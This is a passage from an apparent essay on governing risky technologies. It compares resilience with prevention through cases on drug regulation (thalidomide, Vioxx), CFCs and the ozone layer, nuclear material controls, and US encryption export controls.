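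He opposed "trial without error", the demand that nobody try anything new without a guarantee against harm. In *Trial Without Error* (1979), a letter he wrote days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that the steam engine would never have met this demand. Proving that no harm will occur means ruling out one hypothetical danger after another, at great expense, while people learn less. Most inventions are unreliable at first and improve because people use them and find the faults.

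The argument also rests on the claim that the same things bring both safety and danger, so a ban removes protection along with risk. Reason's *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, a sympathetic review, gives several examples, such as people burning more coal and wood if a government blocks nuclear power, and more people driving if needless precautions make flying expensive. Wildavsky concluded that regulators should judge a technology by its net benefit, not by whether it does any harm.

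Finally, Wildavsky thought wealth made people safer. In *Risk and Safety*, Wildavsky and Wildavsky cite an estimate that a 15 percent rise in income protects a 45-year-old factory worker about as much as removing every workplace hazard. Money, knowledge and organisation help against dangers that nobody predicted, while a precaution against one predicted danger may be useless against the next. Short (1990), reviewing the book in *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, objects that much of the improvement in health came from governments that monitored disease and looked for hazards, which took more public action than Wildavsky seemed to want.

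Wildavsky accepted prevention under some conditions. In *Anticipation versus Resilience*, he requires that people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and then act accordingly. If they can predict a danger but don't know what to do about it, or know what to do but can't predict it, he still prefers resilience. The 1979 letter also allows precautions against the most likely or most dangerous evils, and in *The Prophylactic Presidency* (1978), Wildavsky and Weiner write that a society in a precarious position has to anticipate difficulties it could not recover from.

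These conditions conflict when a technology is deeply opaque. Nobody has the knowledge that Wildavsky requires for prevention, so his general rule favours waiting. But an opaque technology may also cause a disaster from which nobody recovers, and then his exception favours acting early. He gives no clear way to tell which applies before the harm appears.

Kelsey's decision is also awkward for him, because she was right without meeting any of his knowledge conditions. She needed results from the people who would take the drug, not a forecast. His best reply is that one success proves little, and that a fair test would count every drug the rule delayed.

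### What the 1962 law cost

The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new single drugs a year before the amendments and 15.7 a year in the decade afterwards. The economist Sam Peltzman used the pattern before 1962 to estimate how many new drugs would have appeared without the law, and attributed most of the shortfall to the law. He concluded in 1973 that patients had lost more by going without new drugs than they had gained by avoiding useless ones.

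Critics pointed out that the decline had begun before 1962. A count of new drugs also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough, and some of the missing drugs may have been worthless. Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas later found that drug research had become less productive in Britain as well, though the fall was much steeper in the United States. That suggests the law caused part of the decline, but probably less than Peltzman thought.

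Britain released drugs sooner than the United States and relied more on watching for side effects afterwards. Clark (1980), in *Witches, Floods, and Wonder Drugs*, reports that studies comparing the two systems agreed fairly well that Britain's served the public better. They found that American caution cost more, discouraged new drugs and did not seem to make medicines safer. Clark did not think the studies settled much, partly because economic evaluations are critical of almost every regulation. He wanted to know which dangers the tests caught and which they missed, so that regulators could divide the work between testing and monitoring.

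A simple calculation shows how the two depend on each other. Extra tests are worth the delay if

*p × c × H > L × t,*

where *p* is the chance that a drug hides a deadly side effect, *c* is the chance that the extra tests would catch it, and *H* is the number of people it would otherwise kill before its withdrawal. *L* is the number of lives a good drug would save each year, and *t* is the delay in years.

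Suppose one drug in 50 has such a hidden danger, the tests would catch half of these drugs, and each one released would kill 50,000 people. The tests would then save an average of 500 lives per drug. If a safe drug would save 1,000 people a year, delaying every drug by two years would lose an average of nearly 2,000 lives per drug, so it would be better to release drugs sooner. But if doctors were so slow to notice the danger that each dangerous drug killed 500,000 people, the tests would save 5,000 lives per drug and the delay would be worthwhile. Good monitoring reduces *H*, the harm a dangerous drug does after release, and so weakens the case for long tests.

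Nobody can know these numbers for a particular new drug, but regulators can estimate averages from the thousands of drugs that came before it.

### Vioxx

After thalidomide, governments also built systems for detecting harm from drugs already on sale. In 1964, for example, Britain introduced a yellow card on which doctors could report suspected side effects. Such reports are good for detecting rare and strange injuries, but much worse for detecting an increase in a common condition, such as the heart attacks later linked to the painkiller Vioxx.

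The FDA approved Merck's drug Vioxx in May 1999. About 5,000 patients had taken it in trials, with no sign of extra heart attacks. But if *n* patients take a drug and none suffers a particular side effect, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as *3/n*. For 5,000 patients that is about one in 1,700, which would mean 12,000 injuries among the roughly 20 million Americans who eventually took Vioxx. Extra heart attacks are even harder to detect, because some patients would have had heart attacks anyway.

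An early warning came in 2000, when a trial of about 8,000 patients found that heart attacks were at least four times as common with Vioxx as with naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and the trial had no placebo group that could have settled the question. Vioxx stayed on sale, with a stronger warning from 2002. Then a trial of about 2,600 people, designed to test whether Vioxx prevented growths in the bowel, compared it with a placebo. In that trial, 46 people on Vioxx had heart attacks, strokes or similar events, compared with 26 on the placebo. Merck withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, more than five years after its approval.

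The FDA scientist David Graham and his colleagues estimated in 2005 that Vioxx had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. They applied the risks found in trials to the number of prescriptions, so the figure is uncertain. Even a tenth as many cases would be about equal to the number of people thalidomide is known to have injured.

Vioxx counts against Scherer's confidence in testing before sale, but it doesn't make a good case for relying on response either. A doctor treating an elderly patient for a heart attack had little reason to suspect a painkiller. Even so, researchers had a strong clue within about a year of approval. People then disagreed for more than four years about what it meant, whereas with thalidomide the slow step was finding the cause.

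Merck also had a financial interest in the more comforting explanation, as Grünenthal had when it advertised thalidomide as harmless. Learning from error works badly if the people best placed to notice the error lose money by admitting it. Short criticizes Wildavsky more generally for assuming that companies' short-term interests fit the kind of trial and error that makes people safer, an assumption that Short finds has seldom stood up to research.

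### When an error can still teach

Thalidomide provides some of the best evidence for Wildavsky's argument. In 1965 Jacob Sheskin, a doctor in Israel, reported using it for a painful complication of leprosy, and doctors now also use it against multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A permanent worldwide ban would have deprived those patients of a valuable treatment. The FDA allowed thalidomide's sale in 1998 under strict rules: doctors and patients had to register, and women who might become pregnant had to use two forms of contraception and take monthly pregnancy tests. These rules are the kind of prevention Wildavsky accepted, because doctors now know what the harm is and how to avoid it. But they still depend on people following them. In Brazil, Vargesson reports, leprosy patients have shared their pills, and more children have been born with the same injuries.

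Morone and Woodhouse (1988) explain in *Averting Catastrophe* that trial and error fails when an error affects a vast number of people at once, when it does irreversible damage, or when the evidence takes too long to appear. The harmful effects of the pesticide DDT, for example, took about 25 years to establish.

Thalidomide had several of these features. Medicine still recovered and became safer, but the children harmed by the drug did not recover. Wildavsky held that a whole system stays safe only if its parts take risks and sometimes fail, and he admitted that he cared more about total benefits than about who received them. Short thinks this leaves out fairness. The people who gain from an experiment are often not the ones who suffer when it goes wrong, and thalidomide harmed its victims before they were born.

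Wildavsky offered a way to reduce that harm. He wrote that people should "sample the unknown in small doses", and by that standard the launch of thalidomide was a bad experiment, because companies sold it in dozens of countries while nobody systematically checked the results. A modern drug trial comes much closer to his advice. A few volunteers take the drug first, then hundreds of people, then thousands, and investigators must record what happens to them. In this sense, testing before release is itself a form of trial and error, but one that limits how many people each error can hurt.

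Learning from error fails when a harm is too rare or too slow to show up in a trial, or when it appears only after millions of people have used a product. It also fails when the thing being tested can spread by itself, because even the smallest dose may be too large.

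## CFCs and the ozone layer: a harm found late and contained

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases once used in refrigerators and spray cans. A trial like those drug companies now run would not have shown their danger, because a person could breathe small amounts for years without injury. The harm came from everyone's combined emissions and occurred more than ten kilometres overhead, decades after the gases went on sale.

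### Why CFCs looked safe

Early refrigerators ran on ammonia, sulphur dioxide or methyl chloride, and a leak could poison the household. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, looked for something safer and chose a CFC. He demonstrated it to the American Chemical Society in 1930 by filling his lungs with the gas and blowing out a candle, which showed that it was neither poisonous nor flammable. Those were the right tests for a gas used in kitchens, and CFCs passed them because they react with almost nothing. Manufacturers later used CFCs to blow foam, clean electronics and propel deodorant.

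The same stability let CFCs build up in the air. Rain and chemical reactions remove many pollutants from the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but they remove almost no CFCs. James Lovelock, a British scientist who had invented a very sensitive gas detector, looked for CFC-11 on a voyage to Antarctica in 1971 and found it all along the route. He and two colleagues reported in 1973 that such gases presented "no conceivable hazard".

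Sherwood Rowland, a chemist at the University of California, heard about these measurements and wondered what eventually became of the gas. He and Mario Molina gave an answer in *Stratospheric Sink for Chlorofluoromethanes* (1974). Over several years, CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms, absorbs most of the Sun's harmful ultraviolet light. High in that layer the light is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and free a chlorine atom. Two reactions follow:

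*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen. It then passes that atom to a free oxygen atom and can react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy roughly 100,000 ozone molecules before it leaves the stratosphere, so gases that made up less than a billionth of the air could damage the ozone layer.

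### Bans on a theory, and a shrinking estimate

Nobody had yet measured any loss of ozone. Manufacturers called the idea unproven, and DuPont, the largest producer, promised to stop making CFCs if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. Even so, the United States acted on the theory and banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, and Canada, Sweden and Norway took similar steps. Spray cans used more than half of all CFCs, and replacing the CFCs in them was cheaper than in other products because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or simple pumps. World production fell for several years, then rose again as refrigeration, foam and electronics grew, and by 1987 it was close to its 1974 level.

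Meanwhile the danger seemed to shrink. In 1979 the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16 percent of the ozone layer. By 1984, after chemists had measured the reaction rates more accurately, it had lowered its estimate to 2 to 4 percent. But like the designers of the Bravo bomb, the chemists had left out an important reaction, and ozone over Antarctica was already collapsing.

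### The hole over Antarctica

The British Antarctic Survey had measured ozone at its Halley Bay station since 1957, long before anyone suspected CFCs of harming it. Scientists measure the ozone overhead in Dobson units, 100 of which would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level (NOAA 2026). Halley Bay's readings for October, in the Antarctic spring, fell from about 300 units to about 200 by 1984. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin reported the fall in May 1985, in *Large Losses of Total Ozone in Antarctica Reveal Seasonal ClOx/NOx Interaction*.

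An American satellite, Nimbus 7, had been measuring ozone over the whole planet since 1978. Its software flagged anything below 180 units as a probable error, since nobody had ever seen values that low, but it kept the data, although many accounts say it threw the low readings away. NASA's scientists noticed the cluster of flags in 1984 and checked the readings against a ground instrument at the South Pole, which had wrongly shown normal ozone. They were still working through the problem when the British paper came out, and the stored data then showed a hole the size of a continent.

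The satellite had far better coverage than Halley Bay, but its data processing relied on an assumption about which ozone levels were possible. Farman's group measured ozone in only one place, but its long record there made the change hard to explain away. When a danger cannot be foreseen, a simple record kept for no special purpose can be more useful than a better instrument whose designers have decided in advance which results to believe.

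Molina and Rowland were right that chlorine destroys ozone, but they did not foresee a hole. Most chlorine in the stratosphere is in compounds that do not destroy ozone. In the polar winter, a ring of winds called the polar vortex encloses air over Antarctica, and the air gets cold enough for thin clouds to form. Susan Solomon and colleagues proposed in 1986 that reactions on the cloud particles turn those compounds into chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into chlorine atoms in spring. Research aircraft flew into the hole in August and September 1987 and found that ozone dropped sharply wherever there was more chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above.

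### The treaty and its timetable

Governments signed the Montreal Protocol on 16 September 1987, two weeks before the aircraft teams announced their results. The first version required industrial countries only to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the century and to freeze their use of halons, the bromine-based gases in some fire extinguishers. Chlorine in the stratosphere would have kept rising under those terms.

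But the negotiators had made the treaty easy to tighten. Expert panels review the science at least every four years, and member countries can speed up cuts to gases the treaty already covers without ratifying a new agreement. In 1990 they agreed to phase out CFCs completely, and in 1992 they brought the deadline for industrial countries forward to 1996. Developing countries had until 2010 and received money for the change. Trade restrictions made it costly to stay outside the treaty. Every country eventually joined, and by November 2026 the members had phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty.

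Collingridge called a technology corrigible if people could easily change it. In the CFC case, the rule was corrigible. It started weaker than the danger required but could easily be strengthened as the evidence came in.

*Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* cites the treaty as a "speedy human response", which depends on when the clock starts. The treaty came two years after the report of the hole but thirteen after Molina and Rowland's warning. For the response-time condition, the clock starts at the first detectable sign, and in hindsight the October losses at Halley Bay were visible by about 1980. Scientists took until 1987 to report them and pin down the cause. Governments took until 1990 to decide on a full phase-out. Chlorine over Antarctica stopped rising in about 2000. That gives

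*7 years to detect + 3 to decide + 10 to deploy = 20 years.*

Twenty years was fast enough to prevent serious ozone loss over the places where most people live, but not to prevent the ozone hole, which had formed before anyone published anything about it. Whether the response succeeded therefore depends on whether the hole itself was an acceptable harm.

### The world without the treaty

In *What Would Have Happened to the Ozone Layer if Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) Had Not Been Regulated?* (2009), Paul Newman and colleagues estimated how long the second window was. They simulated a world in which ozone-depleting gases grew by 3 percent a year. By 2020 that world had lost 17 percent of its 1980 ozone, and by 2065 it had lost 67 percent. The polar holes lasted all year. In the 2050s the lower stratosphere over the tropics became cold enough for the cloud reactions, and ozone there fell to almost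 nothing within about five years. By 2060, sunburn-causing radiation in the northern summer had more than doubled.

Actual ozone loss has been about 2 percent of the global average, according to figures in *Towards defining an environmental investment universe*. The simulation exaggerates what the treaty achieved if it is taken as a forecast, because it assumes that nobody would have acted for 80 years while sunburn got worse. A later treaty would probably have prevented the worst of the losses. The simulated sudden collapse of ozone in the tropics is a more useful result, because a society that had judged the danger by the gradual losses of earlier decades would have had little warning of it.

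A late treaty would also have been slower to work than an early one looks. When a faulty product leaves the shops, the injuries soon stop. CFCs stay in the air, and the share left *t* years after the last release is

*e^(−t/T),*

where *T* is the average lifetime of the gas. For CFC-11 that is about 50 years and for CFC-12 about 100, so half a century later 37 percent of the first and 61 percent of the second remain. Had governments waited until the loss was intolerable, people would have had to live with it for generations.

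The actual recovery shows the same delay. Ozone-depleting substances over Antarctica have fallen by about a third since 2000, relative to the level before the hole. If current policies continue, ozone should return to 1980 levels by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the official 2022 assessment cited by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) in *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026.

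The ozone hole's size in a single year is a poor guide to the trend. WMO (2026) ranks the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, while NOAA found the 2026 hole to be the seventh largest in 48 years. An unusually strong polar vortex caused the difference, and NOAA still expects recovery later this century. The 2026 hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels. Someone who tracked only the hole's size, and not the gases, could easily have concluded in 2025 that the problem was nearly over and in 2026 that the treaty had failed.

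### The return of CFC-11

Countries had reported almost no production of CFC-11 since 2006, so its concentration should have fallen steadily. But Stephen Montzka and colleagues (2018), in *An Unexpected and Persistent Increase in Global Emissions of Ozone-Depleting CFC-11*, found in the monitoring network's data that the decline had slowed by about half after 2012. Their best explanation was that emissions had risen by some 13,000 tonnes a year, or about a quarter. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which pointed to a northern source, and air reaching Hawaii carried the extra CFC-11 together with other industrial gases from eastern Asia.

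In *Increase in CFC-11 Emissions from Eastern China Based on Atmospheric Observations*, Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) traced much of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They modelled where the wind had come from on days when stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma recorded spikes of the gas. Meanwhile, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had questioned Chinese makers of insulating foam, and 18 companies admitted using CFC-11. The Chinese government carried out inspections and closed illegal production sites. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase.

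About seven years passed between the first increase in emissions and the reversal, and detection took up most of that time. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* estimates that the gas released up to that point had very little effect on ozone. However, foam releases its gas slowly over decades. If producers had put most of the new CFC-11 into foam, they would have made about six times as much as had escaped, and Antarctic recovery could be delayed by about two years even if production ended over the following decade.

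This investigation was impressive, but it is weak evidence that people can respond to an unknown danger. By 2018 scientists knew which gas to measure, how fast it should decline and what damage it did. The stations were being used to enforce a ban, and without that ban nobody would have thought 13,000 tonnes of CFC-11 worth investigating.

The network also had stations close enough to trace some of the emissions. Rigby and colleagues could account for only about half of the global increase, because large parts of the world have no such station. In November 2026, the treaty's members discussed new stations in poorly covered regions but could not agree on the arrangements, the Ozone Secretariat reports. WMO has warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery is disappearing, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

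Legal emissions may now matter more than the illegal ones did. The treaty exempts ozone-depleting substances that factories use as raw material for other chemicals, on the assumption that little escapes. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate that typically 3.6 percent of production leaks, compared with the usual reference figure of 0.5 percent. If leakage continues at that rate, it could delay the recovery of ozone over the middle latitudes by about seven years. *Rapid increase in dichloromethane emissions from China inferred through atmospheric observations* estimates that dichloromethane, an industrial solvent the treaty does not cover, could delay Antarctic ozone recovery by about five years if emissions stay near their 2019 level.

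Industry replaced CFCs first with HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then with HFCs, which do not damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. Governments added HFCs to the treaty in 2016 (International Ozone Commission, *World Ozone Day 2026*, 2026). Production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023.

### How much was luck

Paul Crutzen, who shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Molina and Rowland, concluded in his Nobel lecture that "mankind has been extremely lucky". Industry had used chlorine in its refrigerants for reasons unrelated to ozone. Atom for atom, bromine destroys ozone dozens of times more effectively, partly because it spends much less time in harmless compounds. If industry had used bromine instead, Crutzen argued, an ozone hole could have opened everywhere and in every season during the 1970s, probably before chemists knew enough to explain it.

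Other conditions, some of them lucky, also helped contain the harm. Sunlight keeps making new ozone, so the layer repairs itself once the chlorine is gone. Parson observes in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that late control counts as a success only if the environment does not collapse in the meantime. Because a few large companies made most CFCs (DuPont alone supplied about a quarter) and the damage was the same whatever people used them for, governments could restrict production without monitoring hundreds of millions of refrigerator owners. Substitutes were also feasible, although firms invested seriously in them only once they expected regulation. DuPont had cut back its search in the early 1980s, when new rules became less likely.

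The response to leaded petrol, another of Midgley's inventions, was much slower. Nielsen groups it with CFCs as an invention whose critics had little effect. But CFCs had no critics for more than forty years, whereas everyone already knew that lead was a poison. Midgley found in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and in 1924 five workers making it at a plant in New Jersey died. Public-health experts warned the next year that exhaust would slowly poison the public. A government committee found no sufficient reason for a ban and asked for more research, which the industry paid for and dominated for decades. The United States began to cut lead in petrol in the 1970s, and Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars in 2021, 96 years after the warning. Although lead was a known poison, the injury was hard to detect because it was a small loss of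 health and intelligence spread over whole populations, which no doctor could see in a single patient, and the makers had no wish to look for it.

### What each side can claim

Supporters of rapid response can fairly say that no safety test available in 1930 would have caught the danger. They can also fairly say that people found it through open research and routine measurement, and contained it before most of the world suffered much. Forbidding CFCs at the start would have kept poisonous gases in people's kitchens to prevent a harm nobody could have described. Supporters can also argue that the treaty's weak early terms helped, since governments might never have signed the 1992 terms in 1987.

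The response to CFCs took twenty years, and it worked because the harm took decades to double. It would have been far too slow if industry had used bromine compounds instead of CFCs, a possibility Crutzen raised.

Supporters of prevention can cite the spray-can bans, which came before any measured damage, and the treaty, which was signed before scientists had settled the cause of the hole and whose remedy was itself a ban. They can also argue for a rule that requires no foresight about ozone: caution about releasing large amounts of any substance that lasts for decades and cannot be recovered. Midgley's contemporaries knew that CFCs were extraordinarily stable, so such a rule could have applied from the start. It need not have banned CFCs, since makers could have sealed refrigerators better, recovered the gas from old ones and kept it out of deodorant, a modest sacrifice compared with giving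 up safe refrigeration. The rule would have restricted many persistent substances that turned out to be harmless, but it would also have slowed the release of CFCs, leaving more time to discover and respond to a danger no one had foreseen.

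## Uranium and encryption software: when control of a technology can be enforced

Governments could restrict CFCs by dealing with a few chemical companies, because nobody could make the gases at home. A chokepoint is a scarce material, facility or supplier that every user of a technology needs and that somebody can watch or control. For nuclear weapons, the fuel is a chokepoint. In the 1990s the United States tried to restrict encryption software, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, but never found a chokepoint that worked.

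### The hard part of a bomb

The basic principles of a nuclear bomb have been public for decades, but the material is hard to get. A bomb needs atoms that split when a neutron hits them and release enough neutrons to split others, which in practice means highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains such a reaction, and bomb designers want about 90 percent. The rest is almost all uranium-238, which behaves nearly identically in chemical reactions. An enrichment plant therefore has to separate the two by a difference in weight of about 1 percent, repeating the process many times. If the plant's waste still contains 0.3 percent uranium-235, each kilogram of weapons material requires

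*(90 − 0.3) ÷ (0.71 − 0.3) ≈ 219 kilograms of natural uranium.*

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, uses 25 kilograms of uranium-235 as its benchmark for one bomb. A bomb-maker starting from natural uranium would have to process about six tonnes to get that much.

Plutonium hardly exists in nature. Reactors make it from uranium-238, and workers must then extract it from spent fuel so radioactive that it would kill them without heavy shielding. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as the amount at which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out.

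Anyone who wants to build a nuclear bomb therefore needs an enrichment plant or a reactor, unless they obtain the finished material. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) lists significant enrichment plants in only 14 countries. Most of these plants make fuel for power stations, which usually contains 3 to 5 percent uranium-235 and cannot explode like a bomb. Because of this difference, governments can permit enrichment for fuel and forbid it for bombs. But the same machines can do both, and the early stages of enrichment take most of the work. Enriching uranium to 60 percent takes about 99 percent of the work needed to reach 90 percent.

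### Inspectors and exporters

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, declare their nuclear material and let the IAEA check it. Inspectors compare a plant's records with the material on site, seal containers, install cameras and take samples that can reveal undeclared enrichment. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 inspections and other checks in the field, kept nearly 1,400 cameras running and verified more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

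Inspection is meant to detect missing material before anyone is harmed, but it does not physically prevent a government from taking the material. The IAEA tries to notice within about a month if enough plutonium or highly enriched uranium for a bomb has gone missing, because a prepared government might need only weeks to turn it into a weapon. Other governments then have to respond before the bomb is ready.

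Export controls are meant to make that step harder. The main supplier countries keep lists of reactors, centrifuge parts and other equipment, and sell the most sensitive items only to buyers that accept inspection. They also screen exports of ordinary industrial goods that could help a weapons programme.

In 1963 President John F. Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. Today nine countries have them: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that together they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026.

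*Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (Kühn, 2019) notes that governments took almost a quarter of a century to agree on global rules against the spread of nuclear weapons, and by then five countries had openly tested them. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Physics Today) recounts that Britain and the United States persuaded Libya to give up its programme, but Iran continued its own.

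In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan write that enforcing control of uranium has required decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. In June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and nuclear sites were attacked again in the war that began in February 2026, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

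The 2025 attacks on Iran destroyed or badly damaged the three plants known to be operating, but they also disrupted monitoring. Before the attacks, Iran had an estimated 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, reports Kelly (2026), in *Iran deal grants access to nuclear inspectors, IAEA chief says*. That is enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. In July 2025 Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. The stock was still unaccounted for in November 2026, and inspectors had not returned to any of the bombed sites, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes another plant, at Isfahan, that Iran declared on 12 June 2025. The bombing began the next day, when inspectors had planned to visit, and the agency still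 does not know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material.

### How much the material matters

The physicist Scott Kemp, a former adviser to the US State Department, argues that controls on technology cannot explain why so few countries have nuclear weapons. The wartime American enrichment plant covered 44 acres and used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. A modern plant uses centrifuges, which spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier atoms drift outward. By the 1960s, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria, run on one diesel generator and enrich enough uranium for a bomb each year. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) quotes Kemp's 2014 estimate that such a plant might cost as little as $20 million.

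Figures for existing plants also suggest that a secret one could be small. Engineers measure enrichment in separative work units, and enriching the uranium for one bomb takes roughly 5,000. Kristensen and Korda put the capacity of one commercial plant in New Mexico at 4.3 million units a year, more than 800 times what a bomb requires.

Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, concludes that nearly every country could build a basic centrifuge without foreign help or controlled imports, and that a secret programme would be very hard to detect. He studied 21 centrifuge programmes and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries. Fourteen countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources, according to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014). In MIT News' *3 Questions*, Kemp says most countries able to build a bomb have chosen not to because they value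 their economic and security ties with the United States and others, and many regard forgoing the bomb as part of being a responsible country. He would therefore put more effort into reducing the threats and the desire for status that make governments want nuclear weapons.

Japan has 8.6 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own territory, enough for more than 1,000 bombs by the IAEA's measure, so a shortage of material cannot explain why it has built none. American protection probably explains much of it, since an ally that can rely on another country's nuclear deterrent has less need of its own.

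In *Proliferation Persuasion*, Volpe (2015) counts only a handful of countries that have acquired the technology to make nuclear material for weapons, far fewer than Kemp's account might suggest. But like Kemp, he finds that most of them delayed building a bomb or decided against it. According to Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, American experts have argued since 1945 over whether to restrict the supply of technology or reduce the demand for weapons.

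Kemp seems mostly right about governments. Cheap centrifuges removed much of the technical barrier decades ago, yet there was no rush of new nuclear powers. But his evidence does not show what would happen if anyone could buy plutonium. Political restraint also depends partly on inspection, because Japan's neighbours can rely on seals and measurements as well as on Japan's word.

Controlling nuclear material matters more with small groups than with governments. A terrorist organisation has no alliance to lose and may have no territory to threaten, so diplomacy and deterrence have little effect on it. It would also have much more difficulty than a government in building a secret enrichment plant. Deterrence has probably done more than inspection to stop the nine nuclear powers from using their weapons, but it works best when the owners are few and known, and controlling the material helps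 keep them few and known.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption protects bank transfers and medical records, but also hides criminals' messages from the police. For much of the twentieth century it was mainly a tool of armies and spies, and American law treated it as a weapon, so companies needed a licence to sell strong encryption abroad. In the 1970s academics began to publish powerful methods of their own. An employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, warned a professional society that a talk by Stanford researchers might break export law. The talk went ahead after Stanford consulted its lawyers, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996).

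The controls aimed to keep foreign encryption weak enough to break. A key is a string of binary digits, or bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. For years the government readily licensed only products with keys of about 40 bits, which allow roughly a trillion possibilities. If a computer could try all of those in a day, trying every 128-bit key would take

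*2¹²⁸ ÷ 2⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁸ days,*

or nearly 10²⁴ years. Strong encryption therefore threatened to put messages permanently beyond the NSA's reach, unless it found a flaw or stole the key.

In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would give telephones strong encryption while the government kept a copy of each chip's key. *History of the First Crypto War* says this proposal truly started the dispute. Officials promised to use the keys only with legal authority. Critics feared abuse, and foreign customers had little reason to buy a telephone that American agencies could listen to. In 1994 the researcher Matt Blaze found that users could keep the strong encryption but block the government's access. The system used only a 16-bit code to check the data identifying each chip's key, so a user could generate false data until some passed, which took 65,536 attempts on average. Few people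 bought the chip, and the government abandoned it.

Meanwhile, strong encryption software was spreading. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991 as a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon reached computers abroad. Federal prosecutors investigated him for about three years for possible violations of the Arms Export Control Act, then closed the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, MIT Press published PGP's code as a book. Printed books could legally leave the country, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer version back into a computer.

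The State Department had already drawn the same odd distinction when it allowed the engineer Philip Karn to export a book containing encryption code but not a disk containing the same code. Karn sued and lost in the trial court. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein also sued, and in his case a federal court ruled in 1996 that computer code is a form of speech. A panel of appeal judges agreed in 1999 that the licensing rules violated the Constitution. The appeals court then decided to rehear the case, but the government changed the rules before the rehearing.

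On 14 January 2000 the US government published revised rules that let companies export most strong encryption. *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st* (Diffie and Landau, 2000) reports that the industry saw the rules as a victory. Losses in court and commercial pressure both contributed to the change. *International Cryptography* (Schneier, 1999) notes that foreign companies were already selling hundreds of encryption products. The controls were costing American companies sales without keeping encryption from foreigners.

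### Why copying defeats a border

Someone who steals a kilogram of enriched uranium has far too little for a bomb, and the theft leaves a gap in the owner's records. Copying a program yields all of it and leaves the original in place, and anyone who receives the copy can copy it again.

Suppose 10,000 people have a program and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sending it abroad. The chance that at least one does is

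*1 − 0.999¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.995 percent.*

Even if border guards stopped nine out of ten of those people, the chance would still be about 63 percent. This calculation assumes that each person decides independently. But even a much lower chance would be a poor basis for a ban, because one success is enough and the authorities cannot take the program back. Foreign programmers could also write their own versions from published mathematics.

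The controls did slow the use of strong encryption in ordinary products, since many companies preferred to sell one weak version everywhere. In 2015, after the policy had ended, researchers found that attackers could still trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then were easy to break.

Law enforcement lost some access to data when the controls ended. In 2016 the FBI tried to force Apple to help unlock an iPhone used by one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. Brookings' *A brief history of U.S. encryption policy* includes this case in a series of disputes going back to the Clipper chip. The FBI eventually got into the phone with an outside company's help. This approach can work, but investigators have to repeat it for each phone.

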